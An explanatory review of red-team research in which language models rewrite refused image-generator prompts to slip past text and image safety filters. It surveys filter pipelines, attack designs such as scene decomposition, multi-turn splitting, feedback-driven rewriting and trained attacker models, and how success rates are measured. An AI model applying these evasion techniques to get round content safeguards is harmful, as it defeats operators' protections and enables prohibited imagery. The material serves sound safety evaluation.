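# Language models that rewrite blocked image requests: success rates, costs and limits

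## How image generators screen requests

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Commercial examples include OpenAI's image models, available through the chatbot ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini and Imagen models. OpenAI says its service produces about 4 billion images a week, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). Both companies forbid some kinds of images. For example, Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's models, bars sexually explicit images, hate speech, harassment and material that facilitates terrorism or self-harm, among other things, and its services refuse requests for them.

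Whether a service refuses a request can depend on how the user words it. Since late 2023, red teams (researchers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) have used large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to reword refused requests, and have counted how often the new wording gets through. Here, a sensitive prompt is a request that the service refuses when the user states it plainly. The attacker model is the language model that turns it into a rewritten prompt, which is meant to pass the filters and still produce the same picture. The target service is the image generator being tested, together with all its filters. The meaning of a success rate depends heavily on those filters, their order and the information each one has.

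### From prompt to picture

The first check on a request is usually a text filter, which runs before the service makes any image. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which rejects every prompt that contains a listed word. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025), a study of OpenAI's older DALL·E models, also describes filters that convert the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. These filters reject prompts that are too close to known prohibited content. Newer text filters pass the whole request to a language model, which checks it against a written policy.

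A text filter is cheap because it stops a request before the operator pays for an image. However, it has to predict the image from the wording alone, which is an unreliable guide. It may block a request for a schoolbook illustration because of an alarming word, or allow a request that describes a forbidden scene in innocuous words.

In some services, a language model then revises the prompt. OpenAI introduced this step with DALL·E 3, mainly because the generator produces better pictures from longer descriptions. The step also works as a safeguard. The revising model's training may lead it to refuse the request outright, or it may tone the request down while expanding it. Unlike a blocklist, it responds to the meaning of the whole prompt, but it also runs before any picture exists. Its output varies from run to run, so the same prompt can fail once and pass the next time. The generator's own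 text encoder may also interpret the revised prompt differently from the revising model. Villa and colleagues found such discrepancies in DALL·E 3.

The system then generates the picture, often with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the text remains. The starting noise differs each time, so the same prompt can produce a prohibited picture on one attempt and a harmless one on another.

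The last check is the image filter, which examines the finished picture before the user sees it. Often this is a classifier, a model that sorts pictures into permitted and prohibited. Some filters also use text. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) explains that the filter in Stable Diffusion, an open-source generator, compares the picture's embedding with the embeddings of 17 unsafe concepts. A filter that works on pixels alone doesn't take the wording of the request into account. Even a perfectly rewritten prompt produces the picture that the image filter is meant to block, so the attack can succeed only where the image filter permits more than the text filter or misses something. But pixels carry little context. A realistic picture of a politician under arrest may be satire or a fabricated news photograph, and the filter may be unable to tell which.

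Developers also train the generator itself not to produce prohibited content. One way is to clean the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, describes filters that reduce personal information in the data and classifiers that help keep out explicit material, such as sexual content involving minors. Another way is to train the finished model to decline unsafe requests. This is most natural when one model handles both text and images, as in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), because the model can respond with a sentence instead of an image.

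Rewording a request doesn't help if the generator cannot draw what it describes. But developers can't remove every ability that could be misused. Generators must be able to draw faces, bodies, weapons and crowds for legitimate work, and a deceptive picture of a real person may require nothing else. OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the greater realism of Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes.

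### What a tester can observe

Researchers outside the company generally have black-box access. They send a prompt and receive either a picture or a refusal, but they cannot see the filters' internal scores or how the generator works. Each request for an image is a target call. Studies with the same access can still make different assumptions about the attacker. Yang and colleagues treat target calls as costly because services often charge for them, while Villa and colleagues allow their attacker an unlimited number.

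When a generator returns a picture, no filter has blocked it, but the picture may not break the rules. The language model may have removed the prohibited element when it rewrote the request, or the generator may have drawn something else. Every study therefore needs a judge, which is the classifier, model or person that decides whether a picture breaks the rules.

OpenAI ran prompts designed to provoke violations through Images 2.5 and sorted the results into safe pictures, blocked requests and violations that a user would have seen. For the Sunburst model, the shares were 77.0%, 21.9% and 1.09%. A tester who counted every accepted prompt as a success would have reported a success rate of about 78%, even though almost all of those prompts produced harmless pictures. The shares also varied widely by subject. The service blocked 89.1% of sexual prompts and produced safe pictures for 10.4%,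 while it blocked 9.2% of political prompts and produced safe pictures for 90.4%. An automated judge labelled the results, and OpenAI acknowledges that the labels may contain errors.

### The filters of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

OpenAI had not published the design of DALL·E's filters, so Villa and colleagues tried to infer it, mainly by measuring response times. A check that runs early can produce a refusal sooner than one that needs the finished picture.

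To test DALL·E 2, Villa and colleagues collected 25 words that the service refused, including the names of political leaders, and paired each with a slightly altered version. They sent every word repeatedly and took the median response time. The service rejected all the original words within 0.25 seconds. It also rejected the altered words, but more slowly and with more variable response times. This suggests that a blocklist catches exact matches almost at once and a slower filter then checks the remaining requests. Villa and colleagues suspect that the second filter compares embeddings, but timing alone cannot show whether it does.

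DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2, which suggests that either the prompt was revised before any filtering or the first filter was slower. Identical prompts sometimes failed and sometimes passed, as one would expect if a language model was processing them. Most refusals arrived within five seconds, but a small cluster came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the typical successful image. Villa and colleagues attribute that cluster to an image filter.

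They found some support for this in ChatGPT, where the web interface exposed timing information it should not have, a flaw they reported to OpenAI. Across 362 measurements, a boundary at 4.8 seconds separated prompt revision from image generation almost perfectly. Of the 40 error messages they then collected, those that cited the content policy came before the boundary, and a vaguer message about a problem with the image came after it. They inferred that the vaguer message came from the image filter, but this is their least secure inference, since a technical fault during generation could look the same.

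Villa and colleagues showed that OpenAI had not simply carried DALL·E 2's filters over to DALL·E 3. They sent 84 prompts to both services. DALL·E 3 accepted eight that DALL·E 2 rejected, so it could not have been applying the older filters to the original prompts. It might still have applied them after the revision step, when the text would have been milder. To test this, the researchers took the 100 revised prompts with the highest harm scores among those DALL·E 3 had accepted and sent them to DALL·E 2, which rejected 23.

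They also measured how far the revision softened a prompt. OpenAI offers a separate text classifier, the Moderation API, which returned a score between 0 and 1 for each of eleven categories of harm. If M_O is the list of scores for the original prompt, M_R the list for the revised one, and ‖M‖ the length of such a list as a vector, the change is

(‖M_R‖ − ‖M_O‖) / ‖M_O‖ × 100%.

Over 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, the mean change was −64.46% and the median −83.72%. These figures are for text, and milder text does not guarantee a milder picture. They still make any count of accepted prompts harder to interpret, because a service that accepts a request and quietly makes it harmless has done what its operator wanted.

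### Safeguards and settings in current services

OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to its developer reference page *Create image*. Researchers can no longer repeat the early experiments on the original services. OpenAI had begun replacing them a year earlier, when its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presented image generation as part of GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT. In the addendum, OpenAI called the chat model the first line of defence because it could decline to start the image tool. Classifiers then checked the prompts that reached the tool.

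Images 2.5 keeps this order with stronger components. A language model first checks the request against policy. Requests that pass go to what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, which handles text and images and is trained to reason about a prompt's intent. This model checks everything that enters the image generator, including the user's uploaded pictures, and later checks the result. Images 2.0, the April 2026 version, already had a safety reasoning model at both points. Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026 and has a separate system card, listed in OpenAI's *Deployment safety*.

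Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can set moderation to "auto", the default, or "low", which filters less. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, the error message for a blocked request may state whether the block came at the input or the output stage and give a broad category such as violence. Villa and colleagues had to infer the stage from response times. The current models do not return a revised prompt, so testers can no longer compare it with the original. Developers can also attach an identifier for each end user, which lets OpenAI look for abuse across many requests. The filters described so far judge requests one at a time, but a long series of failed attempts may be stronger evidence of abuse than any single prompt.

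Google's system is similar. A Gemini image model may refuse in words, or a filter may block the prompt or the picture, and the service reports these outcomes differently. Google Cloud's list of filter codes shows that the two filters cover different categories. Violence, hate and sexual content have codes for both prompts and pictures, but toxic language and personal information have codes only for prompts.

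Imagen offers developers more controls, described in Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. They can adjust how strictly the service filters sensitive output, restrict the generation of people and faces, and ask for reasons when it withholds an image. If they don't ask for reasons, Imagen leaves out blocked images without explanation, so a request for four may return two. A tester then has to decide how to count the result, for example as one success or as two successes and two failures. For both companies, a success rate is hard to interpret without the moderation setting, and rates from different settings are not comparable.

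### From substitute tokens to fluent rewording

Early attempts to get past these filters were manual. A team led by Rando worked out which concepts Stable Diffusion's filter covered and devised a way around it. Villa and colleagues put that method's success rate at roughly 50%, while Yang and colleagues measured 23.51%. The gap suggests that such figures depend heavily on the test.

In May 2023, Yang and colleagues automated the search with SneakyPrompt, which replaces the sensitive parts of a prompt with other tokens, the short strings of characters that language software processes as units. It chooses them by reinforcement learning, trying replacements and adjusting its choices to earn a higher numerical reward. One part of the reward is for passing the filter, and the other is for producing a picture close to the original request.

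Yang and colleagues define a successful prompt by two conditions. Write F(M, p) = 1 if the filter F flags the result of prompt p on the generator M, and 0 if it does not. For a sensitive prompt p_t, with F(M, p_t) = 1, a new prompt p_a succeeds only if F(M, p_a) = 0 and the picture M(p_a) resembles M(p_t) in content. The search used a similarity score between the picture and the original text instead of a judge. This score is easy to compute automatically, but it leaves open whether a person would call the picture prohibited.

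SneakyPrompt's search had to call the target service repeatedly, so Yang and colleagues distinguished one-time use of a prompt from re-use, in which an attacker sends a prompt that has already worked to the same service again. Re-use saves calls and attracts less attention, but a prompt may not work twice because generation is random. Villa and colleagues cite a 57.15% success rate for SneakyPrompt against DALL·E 2.

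Its substitutes were often not words in any language. This was a reasonable way to attack a blocklist, which contains only known words, but newer filters used language models that process a whole sentence and can pick out a meaningless string, and they began to reject such prompts. The Divide-and-Conquer Attack (DACA), which appeared in December 2023, instead had a language model reword the entire request in fluent prose. A filter could no longer rely on odd spelling and had to identify the picture the text described.

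## What the language model contributes

DACA and SneakyPrompt used different methods to find a wording that every filter accepts and that still produces the picture the user first asked for. Meeting both conditions at once is hard, although any harmless prompt would meet the first and the original request would meet the second if nothing blocked it. A language model helps because it can describe the same scene in many ways, all in ordinary sentences.

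### The task as a search

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks*, state the task as a constrained search. Let p_t be the sensitive prompt, M(p) the picture that the generator makes from a prompt p, and Sim a score for how well a picture matches a request. The attacker looks for the prompt p that

maximises Sim(M(p), p_t), provided that every filter accepts p.

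Suppose the service has K filters, and let A_k be the set of prompts that filter k lets through. Whether a filter checks the text or the picture, it divides all possible prompts into accepted and rejected ones. The service accepts only the prompts that belong to every set:

A = A_1 ∩ A_2 ∩ … ∩ A_K.

The picture must also match the original request closely enough. If δ is the lowest acceptable score, the matching prompts are

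R = {p : Sim(M(p), p_t) ≥ δ}.

A rewritten prompt succeeds if it lies in both A and R. It can therefore fail in two ways, which *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls under-detoxification and over-detoxification. An under-detoxified prompt is still so close to the original wording that a filter catches it. An over-detoxified prompt passes the filters, but the rewording has removed so much that the picture no longer shows what the attacker wanted. A bypass rate counts over-detoxified prompts as successes.

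*Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the same requirement as Yang and colleagues that the service must have refused the original prompt. Without it, the success rate could include requests that the service would have granted anyway.

The definitions simplify how real services behave. One of Wen and colleagues' definitions compares the new picture with the one the original prompt would have produced, but a service that refuses the original prompt never returns that picture. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the new picture with the text of the original request. Wen and colleagues also treat each filter's decision as fixed for a given prompt, although their description of the generator includes random noise. The same prompt can pass once and fail the next time, so it is more accurate to give each prompt a probability of lying in A.

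### Conflicts between filters

A change that gets a prompt past one check can make it more likely to fail another. *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models* (Deng and Chen, 2023), which introduced DACA, describes two checks in the text filters of the commercial image generators DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, one for whether the prompt is harmful and one for whether it makes sense. SneakyPrompt's meaningless strings may pass the first check but fail the second. A fluent paraphrase makes sense but may keep enough of the original meaning for the filter to identify the harm.

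Substituting tokens and rewording a request with a language model overlap somewhat. In a method called PGJ, for example, a language model chooses replacements for individual words and leaves the rest of the prompt mostly unchanged.

Wen and colleagues express the conflict mathematically. They represent each prompt as a point x in a space of numbers and give each filter a score f(x), with the filter rejecting the prompt when the score is zero or higher. To get past filter m, an attacker moves the prompt a small distance ε in the direction that lowers f_m fastest, which is −∇f_m(x). The score of another filter n then changes by approximately

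−ε ∇f_m(x) · ∇f_n(x).

If the product of the two gradients is negative, this change is positive, so the step away from rejection by filter m also moves towards rejection by filter n. Whether a particular service's filters conflict in this way has to be tested. The formula is only an approximation for blocklists and language models, which do not provide a smooth score.

More filters leave the attacker fewer prompts that can get through. If a proportion ρ_k of some collection of prompts passes filter k, the proportion that passes all the filters cannot exceed the smallest ρ_k. Wen and colleagues suggest that it tends towards the product of all the ρ_k, which shrinks exponentially as the operator adds filters. They attribute this to conflicting filters rejecting overlapping groups of prompts, but overlap raises the proportion that passes. If two filters each accept half of all prompts, 50% pass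 both when the filters reject the same half, 25% when their decisions are independent, and none when they reject opposite halves. An additional filter is therefore most useful when it catches prompts that the existing filters miss.

An attacker can have a high success rate even when the accepted region is small. The proportions describe prompts drawn at random, whereas an attacker searches deliberately and can learn from failures. Wen and colleagues themselves report a success rate above 99% against an older open-source generator with several filters.

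### One picture, many descriptions

Text filters miss some prompts because the same picture can be described in many ways. If a service forbids pictures of birthday parties, its text filter can easily reject any prompt that contains the words "birthday party". But a prompt could instead describe people around a table, a cake with lit candles, and balloons. Each of these is allowed on its own, since cakes also appear in bakery advertisements and balloons at shop openings. The filter has to detect that together they make a birthday party, and if it is too strict, it will also block wedding anniversaries.

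The number of possible descriptions grows quickly with the number of elements in the scene. If there are five elements and ten ways to describe each, there are 100,000 combinations, even without reordering the sentences. An operator cannot list them all. Filtering the images is easier in this respect, because all these descriptions lead to roughly the same picture.

Researchers have used language models to exploit this gap in several ways. One is to paraphrase the whole request. In the imaginary example, a paraphrase would still refer to the celebration as a whole, but less directly. A filter that analyzes meaning has a good chance of catching it because the central idea remains.

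DACA uses decomposition within one prompt, replacing the overall description with descriptions of the parts. Deng and Chen divide the work among several language-model agents, which separate the scene into its visual components, reword any that are sensitive by themselves, and join the results into a fluent prompt. The filter then has to infer the scene from its parts, much as the generator does when it draws them together. Deng and Chen first tried using a single agent for the whole job, but it did less well on complicated scenes.

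Decomposition over several turns spreads the parts across a conversation. It depends on a service that remembers earlier messages, as chat services do so that users can refine a picture step by step. Zhao and colleagues describe such a service as

picture = F_out(M(Mem(F_in(Q)))),

where Q is the series of messages, F_in the text filter, Mem the memory, M the generator and F_out the image filter. The order matters. The text filter checks each message before the memory combines them, but the generator receives the combination. In Zhao and colleagues' definition, an attack succeeds if the text filter accepts every message and the final picture passes the image filter and matches the original request.

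The memory can also hinder the attacker. Some services store the whole conversation, but others keep a summary or retrieve only the passages that seem most relevant, so details from earlier turns may be lost. Attackers of text chatbots often surround a request with a long story, but an image generator may draw the story too, so the picture matches the request less closely.

When Zhao and colleagues did their study, the programming interfaces of the main image generators treated each request separately, so the researchers built a simulated service with memory and filters. They then tested commercial chat services as well. Their formula does not fit every current product. For example, OpenAI's Images 2.5 checks everything that enters the image generator, which should include the combined text and not just the latest message.

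### Four designs

Researchers classify these methods in different ways. *TYPO* (2026), a study of commercial image generators, divides earlier attacks into those that modify, decompose or optimise prompts. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) separates gradient-based methods, which need access to a model's internals, from black-box search and from changes of meaning. Both schemes mix how a prompt is reworded with how a method finds the new wording. A decomposed prompt, for example, might come from one attempt or hundreds. It is more useful to compare success rates by the feedback a method needs, because that determines how much it must interact with the target service for each success.

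In the simplest design, one-pass rewriting, the attacker model rewrites a sensitive prompt without contacting the target service. DACA works this way. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a no-box setting, in contrast to a black-box setting. One-pass rewriting leaves few traces, but the attacker model gets no feedback on which prompts the filters will accept.

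After each refusal, the language model uses the target service's response to guide its next rewrite, but that response may contain little information. According to Wen and colleagues, an earlier method called JailFuzzer receives only a success or failure signal, which doesn't identify the filter that caused a failure. Their own method, CRACK, adds a model that simulates several kinds of filter and predicts which one is likely to block the prompt. A second model revises the prompt, and a third scores the progress.

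Wen and colleagues argue that a prompt which passes all the imitation filters will probably pass the real ones. That depends on how similar the two sets are, and a service may well have a filter that the imitation set lacks. They also assume that an attacker sees only a yes or no, which underestimates what some services reveal. Some of OpenAI's error messages give the stage and category of a refusal. This helps an honest developer correct a mistaken refusal, but it also gives an attacker some of the diagnosis that CRACK is designed to supply.

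In a third design, researchers train the attacker model for the task. Jiang and colleagues' PromptTune has a small open-source language model write two versions of each sensitive prompt, tests both on a generator with safeguards, and trains the model toward the better one. Reason2Attack first trains a model on 400 worked examples and then uses reinforcement learning, with partial rewards so that the model can learn even from failed attempts.

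Jiang and colleagues call PromptTune query-free because the trained model can rewrite a new prompt without querying the target model. Training does need an image generator, and the training set contained 66,000 sensitive prompts, each with two rewritten versions to test. "Query-free" is therefore a fair label for someone who receives the finished model but misleading for the method as a whole. Reason2Attack still sends queries after training, though Zhang and colleagues report that it needs fewer than earlier methods.

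The newest design, *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), searches for general strategies instead of individual prompts. It has a language model write general instructions for composing prompts, test each set on several scenes, and revise the ones that do best. It then uses the best instructions, without further changes, to write prompts for new scenes.

Kharlapenko and colleagues had the language model revise strategies rather than individual prompts because successes on recent services are rare. When most prompts fail, a single prompt's score, based on three target calls, provides little information, while a strategy's score can draw on many prompts. When they kept the rest of the search the same but had the model revise individual prompts, the success rate on a local test system fell from 3.67% to 0.9%. Each run used 2,500 target calls, or about 830 prompts, so successes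 fell from roughly 31 to seven or eight. These were single runs scored by an automated judge, but the gap is much larger than the variation between their repeated runs of the standard method.

RISE also departs from the formal definition because its judge compares the picture with a written description of a violation, not with a particular refused request. A picture can therefore count as a success even if it differs from the scene the attacker model started with.

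| Design | Example | Access to an image service | Feedback | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass rewriting | DACA | None while writing the prompt | None | None |
| Rewriting after each refusal | CRACK | Repeated target calls | Acceptance or refusal, the picture, and the verdicts of imitation filters | CRACK trains the part that chooses the next revision |
| Trained attacker model | PromptTune, Reason2Attack | Many calls during training; afterwards none for PromptTune and some for Reason2Attack | Acceptance and similarity scores | The attacker model itself |
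| Search over strategies | RISE | Repeated target calls during the search and when applying the results | A judge's scores and reasons | None; the search changes only written instructions |

### The human contribution

People can also reword requests by hand. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (2026) finds that simple changes of wording in plain-language prompts can get past several recent systems, without optimisation or access to a model's internals. The language model's main advantage is therefore scale. It can produce and revise thousands of variations, and its user doesn't need to be good at writing them.

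Many automated methods start from prompts that people wrote, so it is often unclear how much the language model contributes. Kharlapenko and colleagues examined RPG-RT, which trains an attacker model on the target's responses, and found that its successful prompts mostly repeated or recombined pieces of the human-written prompts it began with. Prompts from the same starting point had an average similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.54 for RISE. Much of RPG-RT's apparent skill came from the people who wrote its starting prompts. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave it simpler ones, it had no successes by their stricter standard.

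RISE needs less human material, but people still write the definition of a violation, three to five one-sentence scenes, and general guidance on how to develop a strategy. When Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the starting strategy with a minimal instruction and removed the guidance, the success rate fell to 0.3%, or two or three prompts. An ordinary language model can paraphrase almost anything, but this result suggests that it does not automatically find paraphrases that will pass a modern filter.

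### Harmful pictures from harmless-looking prompts

Some studies test for a different failure, in which a prompt that seems innocent produces a harmful picture. *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (Ma, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvPIE, a system that searches for such prompts. It starts with 30 safe prompts in each of 11 categories of harm and repeatedly revises them, using a judge's assessment of both the text and the picture. An attempt succeeds if a classifier labels the prompt safe and a separate judge rates the picture unsafe.

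AdvPIE resembles rewriting after each refusal, but it does not start from a refused request. In the notation above, it has no p_t and therefore no set R of matching pictures. The system can work towards any harmful picture, which makes its task easier in one respect, so its success rates do not measure how often someone can obtain a particular forbidden picture. They are more informative about a generator's tendency to produce harmful content when the wording gives little warning, a problem an ordinary user could encounter by accident.

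The distinction depends on what "safe" means. For open-source generators, Ma and colleagues checked the prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API. Some of their published examples describe injury openly, so a person might not find the wording of a passing prompt innocent. On a commercial service, they counted a prompt as safe if the service accepted it. By that measure, a successful AdvPIE prompt could look exactly like a successful rewritten prompt and differ only in how it was produced.

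### Refusals by the attacker model

The attacker model may refuse to help. Companies train many language models to decline harmful requests, which can include requests to disguise a forbidden image prompt. PGJ originally used OpenAI's GPT-4, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the model now refuses the task. Current commercial models also refused the requests required by MACPrompt, another rewriting method. In tests with RISE, a safety-trained model either declined to write the prompts or did not follow the instructions properly.

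These refusals make it harder to compare success rates over time. A published attack may stop working because the image service has improved its filters or because the language model now refuses the task, and a lower success rate alone does not show which happened. Refusals can also let the language model's provider stop an attack before any prompt reaches the image service. This protection is strongest for models that a company runs on its own servers and can update. Anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep using the old version, and Kharlapenko and colleagues obtained similar success rates with several downloadable models that did not refuse the task.

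## What counts as a success

An attacker model's refusal to write a prompt is easy to record as a failure, but it is harder to decide whether a rewritten prompt has succeeded. The image service may accept the prompt and return a harmless picture, a doubtful one, or several pictures of which only one breaks the rules, and published studies count these outcomes differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. Their examples come from text chatbots, but both conditions also apply to image generators.

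### Three rates

Suppose a tester sends N rewritten prompts and makes one target call for each. Let a_i be 1 if the service returns a picture for prompt i and 0 if it refuses. The bypass rate is

B = (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_N) / N.

For DACA, Deng and Chen report the share of rewritten prompts that the generator does not refuse. This is easy to measure, because nobody has to look at the pictures, and it leaves little room for dispute. But as Jiang and colleagues point out, it is always 1 for a generator that relies on its training for safety and never refuses a prompt.

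The attack success rate brings in a judge. Let J_i be 1 if the judge calls the picture from prompt i prohibited, and 0 if it does not or if there is no picture. Then

A = (J_1 + J_2 + … + J_N) / N.

For the confirmed success rate, human reviewers replace the judge's verdict with their own. If H_i is 1 only when they find a clear violation,

C = (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_N) / N.

Neither A nor C can be larger than B, because a refused prompt produces no picture. If people review every picture, C can be higher or lower than A, since the judge may miss violations or raise false alarms. But reviewing every picture is expensive. Kharlapenko and colleagues use an automated judge to pick out likely violations and then have people check them. C then cannot exceed A, and violations the judge misses are not counted.

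Deng and Chen also report a bypass rate for re-used prompts. They sent 180 prompts to DALL·E 3 ten more times each and counted how many of the 1,800 calls got through. They had chosen these prompts for the quality of the pictures they produced the first time, so every prompt had already worked once. The re-use rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a new rewritten prompt will work at all.

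### Images, prompts and repeated tries

With more than one target call per prompt, a study has to choose what counts as an attempt. If the tester makes k calls for each of N prompts, there are two natural rates:

A_image = prohibited images / (N × k)

A_prompt = prompts with at least one prohibited image / N.

Kharlapenko and colleagues count a prompt as successful if any of its three pictures scores at least 0.7 from their judge, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* also counts a prompt as successful if any of its pictures gets past the filters and is unsafe.

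Zhang and colleagues measure success over a larger unit, the original sensitive prompt. Their attacker model can write up to six versions of each prompt, and the generator makes four pictures from each version. The attack succeeds if at least one of these pictures, up to 24 in total, is prohibited.

The number of tries can change the result a great deal. If each picture has probability q of being prohibited and the tries are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The prompt therefore succeeds with probability

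1 − (1 − q)^k.

For q = 5% and k = 3, this is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The same generator with the same filters would have a success rate of 5% in one study and 14.3% in another.

| Chance per image | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 24 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 21.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 70.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 48.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a well-known comparison of two attacks on the chatbot model Llama 2. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the first was based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per response would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

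They also tried sending the unaltered request 50 times, with the model set to give more varied answers. For 83% of requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier evaluation had scored 88% on the same model, although with a somewhat different judge. A study that allows an attack many tries should therefore allow the unaltered request just as many. The same applies to image services, because some filters block a prompt on one try and allow it on another. If a rewritten prompt gets 24 tries and the original sensitive prompt gets one, part of the apparent effect of rewording is due to the extra tries.

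The formula assumes that every prompt has the same chance of producing a prohibited image, which is rarely true. Suppose 5% of all images are prohibited. If each prompt has a 5% chance per image, 14.3% of prompts succeed within three tries. But if one prompt in twenty always works and the others never do, only 5% succeed, however many tries are allowed. Repetition helps most when many prompts have a small chance of success.

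Kharlapenko and colleagues' data show such clustering. They rescored images from their version of FGPI, an older method that trains an attacker model. Their judge flagged 2.9% of the images, and 6.7% of the prompts had at least one flagged image. Each of the 75 starting prompts had five rewrites. If every rewrite had had the same, independent 2.9% chance of success, 13.7% of the prompts would have had at least one. If each rewrite produced one image, about eleven images were successes, all from five starting prompts.

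Readers can still convert one rate into a range for the other without assuming independence. A successful prompt has at least one prohibited image and at most k, so the image rate lies between A_prompt / k and A_prompt. A prompt rate of 14.3% over three tries means between 4.8% and 14.3% of the images were prohibited.

### Four test cases

The measures differ most clearly on outcomes that are neither a refusal nor an obvious success.

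| Outcome | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | Confirmed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service accepts the prompt and returns a harmless image | Counts | Does not count, unless the judge makes a mistake | Does not count |
| The image is borderline | Counts | Depends on the judge and its threshold | Does not count |
| The image is prohibited but does not match the request | Counts | Counts, unless the study also requires a match | Counts, unless the study also requires a match |
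| One image out of three is prohibited | Counts | One success per prompt, or one in three per image | The same, if reviewers confirm the violation |

Borderline pictures cause the most trouble because they are common on services with strong filters. A rewritten prompt may produce a figure in revealing clothes when the request was for nudity, or a red liquid that could be blood or paint. Kharlapenko and colleagues had annotators label each picture as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as successes. A study with a looser rule could report a much higher success rate from the same pictures.

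Researchers have a better reason to disagree about the mismatched picture. An operator doesn't want its service to produce a prohibited picture, whether or not it is the one the user had in mind, so a safety test should count it. But a user who wanted a particular forbidden scene has still failed. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), a study of harmful text drawn inside pictures, counts a success only if the text is prohibited and matches the original request. Zhang and colleagues' formal definition requires the picture to be similar to the sensitive prompt, but the success rate they describe counts any prohibited picture. Some of their successes may therefore not meet their own definition.

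### Judges compared with people

Most studies use a program to judge the pictures, since they produce too many for people to check. The programs vary in what they examine. *UnsafeBench* (2024), which tests such classifiers, describes NudeNet as a lightweight tool that looks for sexually explicit areas of a picture, while Q16 assigns the whole picture to one of two classes, roughly appropriate and inappropriate. CLIP-NSFW classifies a picture by its embedding. InternVL2 is an open vision-language model that can answer questions about a picture.

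Kharlapenko and colleagues compared these judges with human labels on about 1,300 pictures from several services. They also tested Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, giving it a detailed written definition of each violation. They revised the definitions during pilot runs and finalized them before the main comparisons.

Two numbers describe how well a judge does. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are violations, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge flags:

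precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives).

People labelled 53 of the 189 pictures in the DALL·E 3 nudity set as explicit. Gemini had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.70, which means it flagged about 55 pictures, 37 of them correctly. NudeNet had the same precision but a recall of only 0.08. It flagged about six pictures, four of them correctly, and missed the other 49 explicit ones. InternVL2 found about 42 of the 53, but it flagged about 120 pictures in total, so most of its flags were wrong.

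The table gives precision and then recall for nudity on DALL·E 3 and two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with written criteria | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.91 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.95 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.28 / 0.77 |
| NudeNet | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
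| Q16 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.09 |

Gemini has the best balance on all three, but even its flags are wrong between a third and almost half of the time. The older judges' results also vary widely between services. Q16 found more than half of the violations on DALL·E 3 but less than a tenth on Nano Banana 2. If a study used Q16 to compare the two, Nano Banana 2 could look safer merely because Q16 missed a larger share of its violations.

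Some of these figures rest on very few pictures. The Nano Banana 2 set had only 22 explicit ones, and NudeNet found one of them, a recall of 0.05. Kharlapenko and colleagues also slightly understate how well the older judges did. They put NudeNet's recall on well-protected services at 4–8%, but in their own results it reached 12% on an older Google model and 24% on GPT-Image-2. On Leonardo.ai, where the success rate was much higher, CLIP-NSFW did about as well as Gemini, with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.95. A judge that works well on a permissive service can fail on a strict one because the remaining violations are less obvious.

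For the main nudity set, Kharlapenko and colleagues deliberately included extra pictures that Gemini had scored highly. This was a sensible way to study doubtful cases, but it probably makes Gemini's recall look better than it would be on an ordinary sample, because pictures it had scored too low were less likely to be included.

The threshold matters even more. On a slightly different DALL·E 3 set, Gemini had a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.77 at the usual threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, it made no false alarms but found only 9% of the violations.

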